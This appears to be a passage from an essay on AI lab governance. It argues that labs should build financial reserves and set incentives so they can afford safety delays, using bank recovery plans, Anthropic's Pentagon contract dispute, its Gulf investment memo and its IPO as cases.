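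Finally, a lab should not tie bonuses to launch dates. The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to meet sales targets, and by 2016 they had opened around two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching in March has a similar reason to describe an unfinished test as complete. The lab could instead pay the same bonus for finishing the evaluation properly, whatever the result. The incentive from shares is harder to remove because every employee who owns them gains from a successful launch, but the lab can at least avoid tying vesting to launch dates.

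### How banks plan for trouble

Banks already do a version of this planning. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers in America and Europe required large banks to prepare for their own distress. A recovery plan sets out how a bank would save itself, and a resolution plan, often called a living will, sets out how to close the bank or break it up without causing wider damage.

A European bank's recovery plan starts with indicators, such as its capital and the cash it could raise quickly. The bank sets warning levels above the legal minimum so that it has time to act. Falling below one doesn't trigger a set response, but managers must consider what to do and inform the bank's supervisor. For the invented lab, a sensible warning level would be the $20 billion it needs for a three-month delay. The lab is already below that level, and its executives would know about the shortfall before any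 test failed.

The bank then lists its options, such as issuing shares or selling a subsidiary, and estimates how much each would raise, how long it would take and what could prevent it. The invented lab might be able to sell $5 billion of shares in three months, or draw $3 billion from an unused credit line in a week. Only the credit line would provide money before the lab breached its loan terms, and the lender might withdraw it after a breach. The estimates also keep people from relying on savings that sound large but are small. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access to Claude at no more than $640 million for the first half of 2026, or about $107 million a month, so ending it would cover only a small part of SpaceX's bill.

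Regulators read the plans and can reject them. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly found that five of the eight largest American banks lacked credible plans. Wells Fargo failed to fix its plan by December, and the two agencies restricted its growth until it did. No regulator reviews an AI lab's ability to pay for a safety delay. A lab could ask an accounting firm to test its estimates and report to the board, though the firm couldn't stop the lab from expanding.

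These plans have a poor record in real crises. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022. Three months later, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were about to take another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Fed's emergency facility. Swiss authorities had spent years preparing and reviewing much more detailed plans for Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend instead of using those plans.

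A lab whose customers pay by use could lose revenue in a similar rush, so it should test whether its credit line works and how long a transfer takes. A recovery plan is meant to keep a company in business, but for a lab, unlike most banks, the quickest way to raise money may be to release the model it has just delayed. The plan therefore has to list what the lab will not sell or cut, including its safety evaluations.

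Few of these measures have much public support in the labs' own documents.

| Measure | Documented use by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reserve for safety delays | None apparent. Anthropic holds a great deal of cash, but its RSP's governance rules don't require a reserve |
| Loan or supply terms for safety delays | None apparent |
| Limit on dependence on one customer | None apparent |
| List of revenue to refuse | Partial, through Anthropic's bans on certain customers and uses |
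| Safety officer's review of contracts | Anthropic's RSP |
| Pay not tied to launch dates | None apparent |

Labs may have made some of these arrangements privately, since loan terms and bonus plans are usually confidential. But they have little reason to hide a delay reserve, because disclosing it would reassure people who doubt their commitments.

### The Defense Department dispute

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without any human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei until that Friday evening to drop both limits.

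Amodei publicly refused two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. That is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's executives.

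On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would name the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

The contract was worth $100 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* gives for that month. Hegseth's wider threat was far more serious because Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power and sales, and all three work for the military. The formal designation in March was narrower than the threat, and all three said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Even so, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court that the government's actions could cut the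 company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reported in June that the military's blacklisting still stood and might put off investors. The dispute was still under appeal in October, according to IBTimes UK.

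Anthropic kept both limits, which is good evidence that it will sometimes give up money for a principle. It had fixed the limits before the argument began, and losing the contract could not threaten its survival. By June its annualised revenue had risen to $47 billion. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the limits if the customer had supplied 20% of its revenue.

To judge how much financial pressure a government customer could exert, a lab should count the government's direct spending and also the revenue and computing power that come from companies that depend on it. A lab that counted only each customer's direct spending would miss most of the danger.

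The RSP rewrite that dropped Anthropic's general duty to pause took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. No evidence has emerged that the two were connected, but anyone who judged the company that week only by its public stand against the Pentagon would have missed this large change.

### The Gulf investment memo

Anthropic was less firm about whose investment it would accept. CNBC reported that in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

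Amodei accepted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

He also set limits. Anthropic would seek purely financial investment, and he remained opposed to building large AI data centres in the Gulf. He recognised that investors could gain influence without formal rights, because the company would hope for their money again in the next round. His answer was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to further demands, and then to refuse those demands.

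The memo does some of what a good values review should do. Amodei described the conflict honestly, gave the argument against his decision and said which demands he would refuse. But he explained the decision partly by what competitors were doing, and he set no limit on the amount of investment. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion round.

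Neither investor is known to have gained control over Anthropic's decisions, so Amodei's main limit may well have held. But the risk he described was gradual, and a numerical limit would have been easier to check. The board could have limited funds controlled by undemocratic governments to, say, 5% of any round in 2024, and required a written explanation for going higher. The listing has since reduced Anthropic's need for these investors, but a lab that is still private will need them when it is short of cash.

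### Does commercial strength pay for safety?

Amodei would probably object that commercial success is the best way for a lab to protect its mission. When Anthropic went public in November, he promised that it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. He added that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported.

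Having more money can help a lab keep its safety commitments. Safety researchers need expensive chips and access to the most capable models, and a lab close to bankruptcy can't afford delays. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had so many other customers. In the year it raised the most money, it also paused some of its riskier training and moved the start of its next model to January.

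But more money doesn't necessarily make a lab freer to stop. The $79.4 billion that Anthropic received from the listing is less than a tenth of what it has promised to spend, mostly on computing. Payments due in the year to September 2027 already slightly exceed a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If each new investment leads to larger fixed bills, executives need faster growth to pay them and have more to lose from a long delay than they did when the company was small. Amodei's argument applies only to money the lab hasn't already committed to its suppliers.

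Anthropic could easily set aside some of the proceeds from its listing. If a three-month delay cut its revenue by a third and its costs stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would lose about $6 billion, which is less than 8% of those proceeds. Amodei could put the money in an account, allow only the board's safety and risk committee to release it, and publish the terms.
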